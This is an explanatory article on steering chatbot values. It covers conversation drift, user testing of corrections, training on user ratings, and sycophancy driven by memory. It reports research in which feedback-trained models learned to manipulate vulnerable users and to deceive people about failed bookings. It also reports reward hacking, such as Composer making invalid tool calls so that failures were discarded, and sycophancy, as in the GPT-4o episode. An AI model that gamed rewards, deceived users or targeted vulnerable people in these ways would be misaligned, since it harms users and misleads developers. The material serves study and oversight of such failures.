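In an invented conversation of five turns, A_t is 1.6, 0.8, 0.3, −0.1 and −0.6. The temporal effect is the average, 2.0 / 5 = 0.4, and the net drift is the last value minus the first, −0.6 − 1.6 = −2.2. The model favored value a on average, but by the fourth turn it had moved to the other side. Net drift captures this change, but it depends only on the first and last readings, so one odd reply in either turn can distort it.

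### Which side prevailed

Without steering, all three models tended to favor self-direction over security and universalism over power. When only the user pushed, the assistant tended to follow. Steering the assistant in the same direction as the user added little, except when a prompt steered the largest model.

When the user and the steering pushed in opposite directions, the temporal effect stayed on the side of the model's original leaning in 39 of 48 comparisons. It made little difference whether the user or the steering was pushing toward that leaning. The count may overstate the strength of the original leaning, because it would include a case in which pressure had cut the average from 1.0 to 0.2. But someone who wants an assistant to put security first would still be disappointed if it favored independence, even less strongly than before.

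The averages also don't show how much the effect faded during conversations. When a system prompt told Qwen to favor self-direction and the user pushed for security, A_t was 2.10 after the first reply. By the second it had dropped to between 0.1 and 0.4, where it stayed. Llama-70B's score fell from 1.13 to 0.40 over the ten turns, while Llama-8B's remained between 0.55 and 0.83. Qwen's score dropped partly because the simulated user started pushing only in the second turn. The researchers wrote the opening message, so the first score measures the instruction's effect without opposition.

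That can't explain how Llama-8B behaved when the system prompt and the user both favored power. Its responses moved toward power for three or four turns, then moved back, and by the seventh turn they favored universalism again, though nobody had argued for it. Reminders kept the responses in favor of power in these conversations, but in the trade-off between self-direction and security, reminders worked no better than a single instruction.

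Changing the activations produced less of this reversal but sometimes made the text incoherent. Llama-8B's coherence, scored out of 100 by another model, fell from about 93 to 28 when the added vector pushed toward security. In one conversation, Llama-70B got stuck repeating "lack of lack of". A user would notice that immediately, but an instruction that has stopped working is harder to spot because the replies remain fluent.

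A leaning can also vary a lot without any steering. In one sample conversation, Llama-70B gave a balanced first answer about leaving a stable job, with an A_t of 0.02. By the seventh turn, after the user had talked about boredom and stagnation, A_t had risen to 1.38. By the tenth, when the user was worrying about an empty bank account, A_t had fallen to −0.22. The seventh reply alone would have made the model seem much more in favor of quitting than it was at the start or the end.

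The experiment's main limitation is that one model played every user. Real people may be more persuasive or less consistent. The three assistants were also much less capable than the leading models of 2026, which may keep following an instruction for longer. Ten turns is short compared with a companion chat that lasts for months.

The probe has weaknesses too. The researchers trained it on separate texts, not conversations, and didn't check its readings against human judgments. If a model's internal representations change during a conversation, as they did in the one about chakras, the same reading may mean something different at turn 10 than at turn 1. Because A_t is a difference, a fall in it could mean the model was expressing less of one value or more of the other.

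If the main result applies to other products, a correction should last longer when it is consistent with the model's training. Developers train assistants to be polite, so the training supports a user's request for a contemptuous character to be civil, even if the character's description conflicts with it. A user who wants a soothing assistant to be blunt may have to keep asking.

### Drift over long conversations

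Conversation drift is a change in a model's expressed values during one conversation. It can undo a correction even if nobody argues against the correction, which fits companion users' reports that corrections wear off. Most research on drift concerns personas, the characters or roles that a model plays. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment that found significant drift within eight rounds when Llama 2 talked to itself.

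In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues had seven models play eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000, for more than 100 rounds. The models gradually went back to their ordinary manner. By the end, the number of word patterns that distinguished the characters' replies from a plain assistant's had fallen by 41%. The characters faded more when users asked for help with tasks than when they asked the character about itself. Larger models also drifted, but less. The researchers warn that a tutor told to ask questions could slip into giving answers.

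A model can also drift from its usual manner. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured how closely three open models' activations matched their usual pattern as assistants. They ran 100 simulated conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to the pattern when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The content of the user's latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in how closely the next reply matched the pattern. A correction may therefore seem to hold while the conversation is about something else, then fail when the original subject comes up again.

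Newer models drift as well. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) ran 1,200 conversations in which GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 or one of two open models played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. Four models rated how strongly the student's symptoms showed, on a scale from 0 to 54. Without reminders, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6 over 28 messages.

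| Reminder | Reduction in the rate of decline | Average final score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.6 |
| "Remember your persona", in two sentences | 22–27% | 10.6–10.9 |
| The whole description again | 35–38% | 12.9–13.2 |
| Instructions about the specific behaviors that had drifted | 87% | 18.9 |

None of the reminders stopped the drift. The specific instructions probably had an unfair advantage, because the model that wrote them could see the student's ratings on the same 18 symptoms that produced the final score. Still, it makes sense for a user to name the fault, since "You've started mocking me again" gives the model more specific information than "remember who you are".

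Drift can appear quickly rather than build up slowly. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu et al., 2026) studied real sessions in which programmers worked with AI coding agents for hours. A model that says in a fresh chat that it has no favorite programming language may answer "Python" after such a session. Given the text of one long session, 17 of 23 models moved away from the usual assistant manner by at least 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with their answers after filler text of the same length. Across 57 sessions, the shift was present by the first checkpoint and then declined slightly. It also survived compaction, in which the software replaces old messages with a summary.

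One short reminder brought nearly all the models back. This isn't surprising, because the reminder told them that they had no aesthetic preferences, and some of the test questions were about preferences. In a September 2026 update, Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.20 points and GPT-6 hardly at all. Users therefore can't assume that a newer model won't have the problem, or that a correction that lasted on one model will last on another.

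### A before-and-after test

An ordinary user can't read a model's activations, but they can count how often a fault occurs before and after a correction. Suppose an assistant mocks a user for failing an exam. The user argues with it until it apologizes and promises to be kinder. They could test the promise like this:

1. Decide what counts as a failure, in words that someone else could apply. "Insults or mocks the user" is better than "has a bad attitude".
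2. Write ten versions of the message that caused the trouble.
3. Before correcting anything, collect four replies to each version in the old chat and four in fresh chats.
4. Make the correction, continue the old chat for at least ten more messages, and collect the same replies again.
5. Do all of this with two more sets of messages, one that invites the old fault and one that invites the opposite fault.
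6. Shuffle the replies and have somebody else score them without knowing which came first.

In the old chat, the user should edit the test message each time instead of sending another one below it, because earlier tests left in the context may change later replies. Ding and colleagues avoided this problem by asking their questions in a copy of the session, which they then discarded. The fresh chats should all have the same settings. A temporary chat that can read existing memories but not add to them is ideal, if the product offers one.

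The messages should describe a situation rather than ask the model about its values. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), rewording the prompts made models' scores on a values questionnaire vary by 9.3%, while their decisions in scenarios varied by only 2.5%.

Asking one question forty times isn't enough, because a model can answer one wording consistently and still answer another differently. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), the small model Qwen-3 8B gave one right and one wrong answer in 6.6% of pairs when the wording was the same, and in 17.2% when it differed. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), 40% of repeated moral questions got the same answer every time, so repeating them revealed nothing new. Asking only once isn't enough either. For *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), researchers asked 19 model configurations each moral question ten times,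 and the typical configuration gave its most common answer between 63% and 84% of the time, depending on the question.

The scorer shouldn't know which replies came first, because people who hope for an improvement tend to find one. Scorers can also disagree. When Ding and colleagues had five models judge the coding sessions, the models didn't even agree on the direction of the average shift.

### How much chance variation to expect

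The following results are invented. Each number is how many of 40 replies failed.

| Test message | What counts as a failure | Old chat, before | Old chat, after | Fresh chats, before | Fresh chats, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I failed my statistics exam." | Mocks the user | 16 | 4 | 15 | 14 |
| "My brother says only idiots fail that exam. Is he right?" | Mocks the user | 20 | 13 | 19 | 20 |
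| "I didn't study, but it wasn't my fault, was it?" | Agrees that it wasn't | 6 | 17 | 7 | 6 |

Some of these numbers would change if the user ran the test again without correcting anything. Let n be the number of replies in each batch and p the failure rate in the two batches together. If the correction did nothing, the difference between the two rates will be smaller than this margin about 95% of the time:

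margin = 1.96 × √(2p(1 − p) / n)

For the first message in the old chat, 20 of the 80 replies failed, so p is 0.25 and the margin is 19 percentage points. The failure rate fell from 40% to 10%, a 30-point drop that is unlikely to be luck. In fresh chats it fell by only 2.5 points. The promise seems to have worked only in the old chat, as one would expect, since its text exists only there. The fresh chats also serve as a control, since their results would probably have changed too if the provider had updated the model between the two batches.

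The second message puts pressure on the correction. Failures in the old chat fell by 17.5 points, which is within the 22-point margin of error, so the user needs more replies to tell whether the correction holds under pressure. The third message tests for the opposite failure, which is excusing the user. The share of replies that did this rose from 15% to 42.5%. That increase of 27.5 points exceeds the 20-point margin of error, so the correction has probably made the assistant more flattering as well as kinder.

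The margin shrinks slowly as the batches grow. With a failure rate of 40%, it looks like this:

| Replies in each batch | Margin |
|---|---|
| 10 | 43 points |
| 20 | 30 points |
| 40 | 21 points |
| 100 | 14 points |

The true margin is often somewhat wider, because four replies to the same wording tend to be similar and so provide less information than four unrelated ones. Using the same ten wordings before and after partly offsets this. Making more comparisons also raises the chance of a false alarm. The invented table contains six, and if the correction had done nothing, the chance that at least one would exceed its margin is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. It is best to choose the most important comparison in advance and to repeat any surprising result.

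The full test takes 480 replies, far too many for most people. A user who only wants to know whether a large fault has gone can compare ten replies from before the correction with ten from after it, all in fresh chats. If a character was insulting in eight of the first ten and none of the second, the 80-point drop is well beyond the 43-point margin. Ten replies can't show whether a fault has become slightly rarer. The second batch is also worth repeating a week later, since memories and models can both change in that time.

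Moderators can run larger tests because they can reuse old comments and don't have to protect a relationship. They should test the bot on both comments it should remove and comments it should leave alone, and count the mistakes on each separately. Suppose rewording a rule cuts wrongful removals from 12 in 50 to 4 in 50 but raises missed insults from 5 in 50 to 15 in 50. Both changes are larger than chance would usually produce. A moderator who tested only for wrongful removals would deploy the new rule and not learn about the additional missed insults until members reported them.

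## What happens when users' ratings train the model

Unlike a moderator who suspects a rule and can rerun the test, a user who presses thumbs-down can't test the effect of that rating, because any effect comes in a later version of the model, mixed with the effects of everyone else's ratings. Still, rating responses is the only common way an ordinary user might change the model for everybody. Training drift is a change in the shared model caused by training on users' ratings or chats. Opening a new chat removes conversation drift but not training drift, because training drift is in the model's weights.

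### From a rating to new weights

Each rating becomes a training example containing the conversation, the reply and a label, such as 1 for thumbs-up or 0 for thumbs-down. These examples are less informative than the pairs of replies that paid raters compare in standard RLHF, because a user usually rates only one reply and the developer doesn't learn what they would have thought of another. The developer then follows the same steps as in RLHF, but trains the reward model to predict users' ratings. It adjusts the assistant's weights to raise those predictions, releases the new version and collects ratings on that too.

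A reward model trained on users' ratings also scores replies that no user has rated, so this is the stage where one person's opinion begins to affect strangers. If people tend to like comforting replies about failed exams, the reward model may also give comforting replies a high score when somebody describes chest pain.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes using users' ratings to train Meta AI, Meta's chatbot. Users can add a heart to a reply, but only about one message in a thousand gets one. The researchers took a million examples, 10% of them with hearts, and trained a small language model to estimate the chance that a reply would get a heart. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the small model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in hearts. But the small model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false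 ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals, because people seldom give hearts to a refusal.

The researchers then trained three versions of an assistant based on Llama 3 70B. All three received rewards for helpfulness and safety, and two also received a reward for predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Version | Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
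|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is small in absolute terms, from 100 hearts per 100,000 messages to about 128. The side effects were easier to see. Replies became more cheerful, and the two versions with the extra reward asked about half as many follow-up questions. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a person who was still typing.

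Training on users' ratings can cause reward hacking, in which the score rises without improving what the developers wanted it to measure. In one model's training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get a heart, because people often add one at the end of a pleasant chat. Users meant the hearts as thanks, but training on them rewarded the model for ending conversations, which none of those users had asked for.

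### What companies say they do with ratings

OpenAI and Anthropic both say they may train on conversations that users rate. The conversation Anthropic stores includes any custom styles and preferences, so a rating can also send the company the user's attempts to steer the model. Anthropic doesn't train on business customers' chats by default, but it may use a chat if somebody in the business rates it. The owner of a Team or Enterprise account can turn the rating buttons off. Neither company publishes how much ratings count in training.

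Companion companies have described this feedback loop more openly. Replika tells users that the easiest way to teach their companion is to give feedback on its messages, with labels such as "Love", "Offensive" and "Meaningless". It also asks during chats whether the conversation makes the user feel better, the same or worse, and says the answers improve future conversations for both that user and the whole community. In an older blog post, Replika said it used votes to fine-tune (further train) its language model. These statements give some support to users who believe that low ratings teach their own companion, but the ratings also help train other people's companions.

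Ratings can affect replies without changing the weights of the model that writes them. Chai Research, which runs a companion app, described a system in which its model wrote several replies to each message and the app sent the one a reward model scored highest. The company's main goal was retention, the share of new users who still sent a message on day 30. It also planned to use reinforcement learning to get the same effect from a single reply, which would build the preference into the model's weights.

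### Training on simulated users

Too many goodbyes are a minor fault, but users may also give high ratings to replies that harm them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when a model is trained on such ratings. Language models played the users, because repeatedly deploying such a model to real people would have been expensive and ethically doubtful.

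The assistant was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations for four kinds of task. Another copy of Llama played the users and rated the assistant's replies from 1 to 10, except in the advice task, where the researchers used GPT-4o-mini because they found Llama unrealistic.

| Task | Situation | What users rated highly | What the assistant learned to do |
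|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user badly wants to do something harmful, such as gamble or steal | Support for doing it | Encourage it and leave out the consequences |
| Booking | The user wants a ticket, room or table, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Not hearing about an error | Claim success, discourage the booking or carry on as if nothing had happened |
| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful | The conversation after a good experience of it | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
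| Politics | The user asks a question that reveals their opinion | Agreement | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

After each round, the researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the assistant on both groups with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that learns from good and bad examples without needing them in pairs or using a reward model. Then they collected new conversations with the updated assistant and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

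Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds, even though most of it went against the model's safety training. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery addiction was thinking of taking medicine from work to sell. The trained assistant called the plan clever and told her it was borrowing, not stealing. The researchers found similar changes in three sizes of Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google.

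In these first experiments, every user rewarded bad replies, which isn't realistic for therapy. The researchers repeated the therapy task with a mix of users. Vulnerable users still rewarded encouragement, while the rest preferred responsible advice. The assistant's context included notes about each user's character, similar to the memories a product might store. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the assistant learned to encourage them and to advise everyone else responsibly.

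An assistant trained with 10% vulnerable users answered the same message differently depending on the notes about the user. In the message, a man who had been off methamphetamine for three days said he was exhausted and tempted to take a little to get through the week. When the notes described him as overly dependent on the chatbot's guidance, the assistant urged him to take some. When they described him as open to other ways of managing stress, it reminded him of the harm and offered to help him look for alternatives.

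In a follow-up where half the users were vulnerable, the notes didn't mention gullibility. The only clue was the user's favorite color, which was red for vulnerable users and blue for the rest. The assistant learned to target the red group faster than it had learned from notes about character. When the researchers gave both groups identical openings, the assistant could tell them apart only by their later messages. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

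### Why targeting a few users pays

A short calculation with invented ratings shows why 2% is enough. Suppose ordinary users rate a candid reply 7 out of 10 and an indulgent one 2, while vulnerable users rate the candid reply 5 and the indulgent one 9.

| What the assistant does | Average rating if 2% of users are vulnerable |
|---|---|
| Is candid with everyone | 0.98 × 7 + 0.02 × 5 = 6.96 |
| Indulges everyone | 0.98 × 2 + 0.02 × 9 = 2.14 |
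| Indulges only vulnerable users | 0.98 × 7 + 0.02 × 9 = 7.04 |

Indulging every user would sharply lower average satisfaction, so training discourages it. Indulging only the vulnerable users, who make up 2% of the total, raises the average by 0.02 × (9 − 5) = 0.08. A developer watching average satisfaction would see a rise of about 1% and might reasonably take it for an improvement. If a share q of users is vulnerable, the gain is 4q, which is small when q is small but positive whenever any users are vulnerable.

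If the assistant can't be sure whether a user is vulnerable, which response has the higher expected rating depends on the probability p that they are. Indulgence has an expected rating of 9p + 2(1 − p), and candor has 5p + 7(1 − p), so indulgence is higher when p is above 5/9, or about 56%. When the clues are weak, the assistant will mistakenly put some ordinary users above that threshold, as happened in the test with identical openings.

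Selecting only the best-rated conversations can magnify a small group's influence. If vulnerable users have 2% of the conversations and rate them all higher than other users rate theirs, and training keeps the top-rated sixteenth, they supply nearly a third of the positive examples. Real products may also exaggerate a minority's taste because so few people rate anything.

### Why vetoes made some behavior subtler

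One remedy is to have another model remove bad examples before training. Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini for this and tried four versions. In the first, they prompted it to judge whether the assistant's behavior was harmful. In the second, they added a written set of principles to the same question. In the third, they had it score harm from 1 to 5 and rejected anything above 2. In the fourth, they used the rejected conversations as training examples of what not to do. These methods often reduced the harm, but none was best in every task.

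The booking task had the most worrying result. Without vetoes, the assistant learned to tell users that a failed booking had gone through. With vetoes, it instead talked users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The veto model failed to veto many of these conversations, even though it had access to the failed booking and its instructions specifically described hiding an error as deception.

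A veto changes which harmful replies get a reward. Suppose users rate a false flight confirmation 9, a gentle discouragement 6 and an honest report of the error 3. If the veto removes the false confirmation but misses the discouragement, the discouragement becomes the highest-rated reply left. Training will favor it over the honest report, and users are less likely to discover it than a flight that doesn't exist.

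Weak vetoes were only part of the problem. In the therapy and politics tasks, GPT-4o-mini recognized most of the harmful conversations, and the examples left for training were mild. The assistant still learned to behave harmfully from these borderline cases.

Ordinary safety training was also disappointing. In the therapy task, the assistant remained harmful even when standard safety datasets supplied up to 75% of its training examples, although its scores on tests of sycophancy and toxic language improved. The assistant that targeted 2% of users scored about the same on those tests as the original model, so a developer who relied on them would have found nothing wrong.

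The experiment shows that ratings can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often this happens in real products. The booking tool failed every time, and in the advice task, doing something harmful always led to a good experience. The models were small and are now old, and there seems to be no direct replication with newer models or real users. In a related 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, RLHF led models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding answers. Users are probably easier for a model to exploit than paid raters, because it can read a user's conversation and stored memories but usually has no information about a rater.

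### What real users reward

Real ratings give some support to the worry. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined more than 500,000 rated interactions with Claude from late 2024 to late 2025. They used a language model to look for conversations with "disempowerment potential", in which Claude might distort the user's beliefs, make a moral judgment for them or take over a decision that depends on their values. An example of the last is Claude writing every message that someone sends to a romantic partner.

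Conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of these kinds received a higher proportion of thumbs-up ratings than conversations in general. The pattern held across subjects, so more generous ratings for conversations about relationships don't fully explain it. But the ratings came from different conversations, so they don't show that users would prefer the riskier of two replies to the same message. The people who rate conversations may also be unrepresentative of users.

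Ratings were well below average when a conversation showed that a user had acted on Claude's advice or sent a message it had drafted, and these users often regretted it. That suggests companies would learn more by asking for a rating a week later. A delay wouldn't help with every kind of harm, though. Conversations in which users had come to believe something false, such as a conspiracy theory, still got above-average ratings, presumably because the users hadn't realized it was false.

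Sharma and colleagues, two of whom were at Anthropic, also tested whether a reward model for training assistants has the same bias. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts chosen to elicit disempowering replies, then picked the replies that scored highest with a reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. Picking more selectively barely changed the share of disempowering replies. A reward model with broader goals than collecting thumbs-up can therefore avoid the strong preference for such replies found in raw ratings, but this one didn't correct the problem.

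### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update changed how OpenAI used feedback, memory and newer data, among other things. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

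Invented numbers show how that can happen. Suppose the main reward gives a candid reply 7 and a flattering one 6, while the ratings give them 4 and 8. If ratings have weight w and the main reward has weight 1 − w, the totals are:

Candid reply: 7(1 − w) + 4w = 7 − 3w

Flattering reply: 6(1 − w) + 8w = 6 + 2w

Training favors flattery once w, the weight on what users like, is above 0.2. Two changes that each raise w by 0.15 would look harmless when tested separately, but together they would produce a model that flatters users.

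OpenAI gave slightly different explanations of what had gone wrong. In its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In its second, it said only that user feedback had probably amplified the shift and that memory sometimes made it worse. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reported that teams at OpenAI had traced the fault to giving too much weight to exchanges users liked. In all three accounts, ratings contributed. But neither of OpenAI's posts describes a test that removed only the new reward, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery that reward caused.

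OpenAI had tested the update before release. The results of its standard behavior tests looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, which compared the reactions of users who got the new version with those of other users. Users who got the new version liked it and, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, were more likely to return each day. This result was partly circular, because the A/B test counted thumbs-up among its measures and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn them.

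Some expert testers sensed a problem. Members of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the new version praised people too much and did too much to keep them talking. OpenAI released it anyway because it had tested well with users, and later called this the wrong decision.

Users began complaining almost at once. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. Removing the cause required replacing the model's weights, so the next day OpenAI began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

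The rollback didn't fully fix the sycophancy. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had described the last couple of updates as too sycophantic, and one of those was the late-March version that OpenAI restored. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose that version's gains in math, science and coding. They also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, but these cases don't show that training on ratings caused the crises.

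OpenAI promised several changes after the rollback:

- It would add tests for sycophancy to its release process.
- It would treat faults of behavior, including deception and personality, as reasons to stop a launch even if A/B tests looked good.
- It would let some volunteers try certain updates early, and announce even subtle ones.
- It would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and let them choose among personalities.

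OpenAI's posts from that spring came too early to show whether these commitments worked. GPT-5, released that August, was less validating. Researchers at Stanford and Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

The commercial pressure remained. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Measuring whether people come back doesn't reliably avoid the problems with thumbs-up ratings, because the flattering April version had done well on that measure too, and someone who depends on a chatbot may return every day without being better off.

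### Corrupting a model on purpose

Some users deliberately try to damage a model, which nobody involved in the GPT-4o update was doing. Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users got it to post racist and abusive messages. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack. Tay is weak evidence of training drift because some of its worst posts only repeated what users had told it to repeat, but it is a popular warning about letting the public teach a chatbot.

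Ratings give users a slower way to do lasting damage. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) points out that much of the earlier research on corrupting language models assumed an attacker with access to the training data or the reward model. The paper examines how a user could exploit feedback to put unauthorized information into a shared model. This attacker needs only an account, but the attack depends on the company training on their feedback.

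Companies can't easily remove every bad rating. At Meta, Han and colleagues tried filtering out examples in which users had rewarded unsafe replies, but this barely reduced the reward model's bias against refusals. So they left the examples in and relied on the separate safety reward. Safety scores still fell somewhat in both versions trained on predicted hearts. The safety reward may be enough to handle occasional mischief, but the experiment didn't test it against people working together.

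### When feedback finds or fixes real faults

Feedback from users can also improve a model. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the coding company Cursor trains its programming model, Composer, on how people respond to the model's work. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and replies came 10.3% faster. These gains are modest, but Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours.

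Composer also learned to exploit flaws in how Cursor scored it. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a program for reading files. Composer began to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example couldn't count against it. Cursor fixed this by counting such requests as failures. Later, Composer began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward never penalized it for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and changed the reward.

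Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to hide from real users than from a simulation, because people trying to get work done notice when it isn't getting done. That is plausible for programming, where the company can check whether an edit survives and the user can check whether the program runs. A companion app has no comparable test of whether a comforting reply was good for someone. In Williams and colleagues' booking task, users couldn't see that the booking had failed, so they couldn't give the model a lower rating for lying about it.

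User complaints also exposed the fault in GPT-4o after OpenAI's own tests had missed it. The complaints worked because people explained publicly what was wrong, and OpenAI's staff read the explanations and acted on them. A company can use ratings in the same way, treating a cluster of thumbs-down as a report of a possible fault, then investigating it and writing a test for it, without training the model to collect thumbs-up. This gives up some of the speed that Cursor gets from automatic training, but removes most of the incentive to please vulnerable users in ways that harm them.

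A few safeguards for training on ratings have some evidence behind them. Cursor tests each new version before release and watches for sudden changes in how the model works, which is how it caught the drop in editing. Han and colleagues limited the damage at Meta by giving predicted hearts a small weight. Their moderate version didn't get stuck saying goodbye, though it used the word "bye" almost three times as often as the baseline. They suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when a reply already scores well on helpfulness, but left that for later research.

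## Telling a correction from mere agreement

A model can agree too readily even if its developer never trains it on ratings. A user's messages and stored memories can make it defer to the user, and it may then accept a bad correction as easily as a good one.

This is a problem for anyone steering a model, because they usually judge a correction by whether the model accepted it. Suppose a user is 60% sure that an assistant's advice was wrong. They object, and the assistant concedes. How much more confident they should be depends on how often the assistant concedes to sound and unsound objections:

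odds after = odds before × P(concedes | sound objection) / P(concedes | unsound objection)

If a model concedes to 90% of sound objections and 20% of unsound ones, its concession should raise a user's confidence that an objection is sound from 60% to 87%. If it concedes to 80% of unsound ones instead, the user's confidence should rise only to 63%. When the two rates are equal, the concession provides no evidence that the objection is sound.

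In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) count agreement as sycophancy only when a model validates a claim, preference or self-assessment that calls for correction, qualification or resistance. For example, a model should give shorter answers when a user asks for them, but it should correct a user who says that their antibiotics will cure a cold.

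### How a conversation produces agreement

A model continues the conversation it is given. If a user has spent an hour complaining about a manager and the assistant has sympathized every time, another sympathetic reply is the most likely continuation, whatever the manager did.

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, a 2026 paper, found that all three models tested gave up more correct answers when a simulated user repeated a wrong opinion over several rounds than when the user stated it once. The test used multiple-choice questions that each model had answered correctly even after the researchers swapped the options.

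A model may also respond to who the user seems to be. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) independently varies whether a prompt includes the user's identity and whether it includes their opinion. If a model shifts its political stance when given only the identity, it must be inferring the opinion from a stereotype, and it may then agree with a view the user doesn't hold.

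Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages from invented people, with notes on whether each claim deserved agreement, and gave each message to 14 models after different kinds of text. Putting a profile of the person directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. An earlier conversation also raised it, whether it was with that person or somebody else. A long stretch of analytical text lowered it slightly. Personal conversation therefore seems to encourage agreement even when it contains nothing about the user's own views. A language model scored the replies, and its scores matched the majority human judgment on 92% of the 299 replies that people checked.

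*Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) summarizes 80,433 trials by Prasad. In these trials, the length of the earlier conversation mattered much less than whether it leaned toward agreement or correction, and length had a reliable effect only in smaller models. A user who wants an honest opinion may therefore do better to ask in a chat where the assistant has already disagreed with them several times than in one full of praise.

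### How memory carries a user's views forward

Opening a new chat removes the old conversation, but a memory feature can bring the user's opinions back. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested this with real conversations. For two weeks, 38 American college students asked a chatbot running GPT-4.1 Mini whatever they would normally ask an AI, averaging 90 questions each.

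The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten everyday conflicts. They had adapted the conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing cases where the community had said yes. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done something wrong. Each model answered with no context, with a student's full chat history, and with a short memory profile drawn from that history.

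| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with chat history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

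In three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from. Jain and colleagues point out that the profile came with an instruction to personalize the reply, which may explain part of the difference. Unrelated text also increased agreement by 5 to 15 points in three models, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a small decrease, so its effect probably depends on the model.

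The students also rated how closely the model's political explanations matched their own views. Chat history alone made no significant difference. The match improved only when the model had correctly inferred the student's politics, by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) show that a memory system can make a model more likely to adopt a user's misconceptions. They simulated conversations in which a user expressed a misconception about science, medicine or morality, then asked the model a related question. They counted how often a model that had answered correctly without context switched to the answer the user's misconception implied. The moral questions came from stories where people broadly agreed on the right action.

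GPT-5.2 switched its answer on 5.7% of the moral questions when it had the full conversation, and on 41.2% when it had only what the memory system Mem0 had saved. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 1.6% and 40.2%. The effect was much smaller on science questions, where GPT-5.2 went from 1.1% to 3.5%.

The likely cause is that memory systems can save a user's opinion without the assistant's objection to it. If a user says that lying on a job application is fine and the assistant objects, the system may save only "User thinks lying on job applications is fine", and the next chat starts with no sign that anyone questioned it. Mem0's results are consistent with this, since its rate was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the misconception (43.7%) or challenged it (42.1%). Zep, another system, seemed to preserve some of the assistant's objections, and its rate fell from 24.8%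 to 15.7% when the assistant had challenged the misconception.

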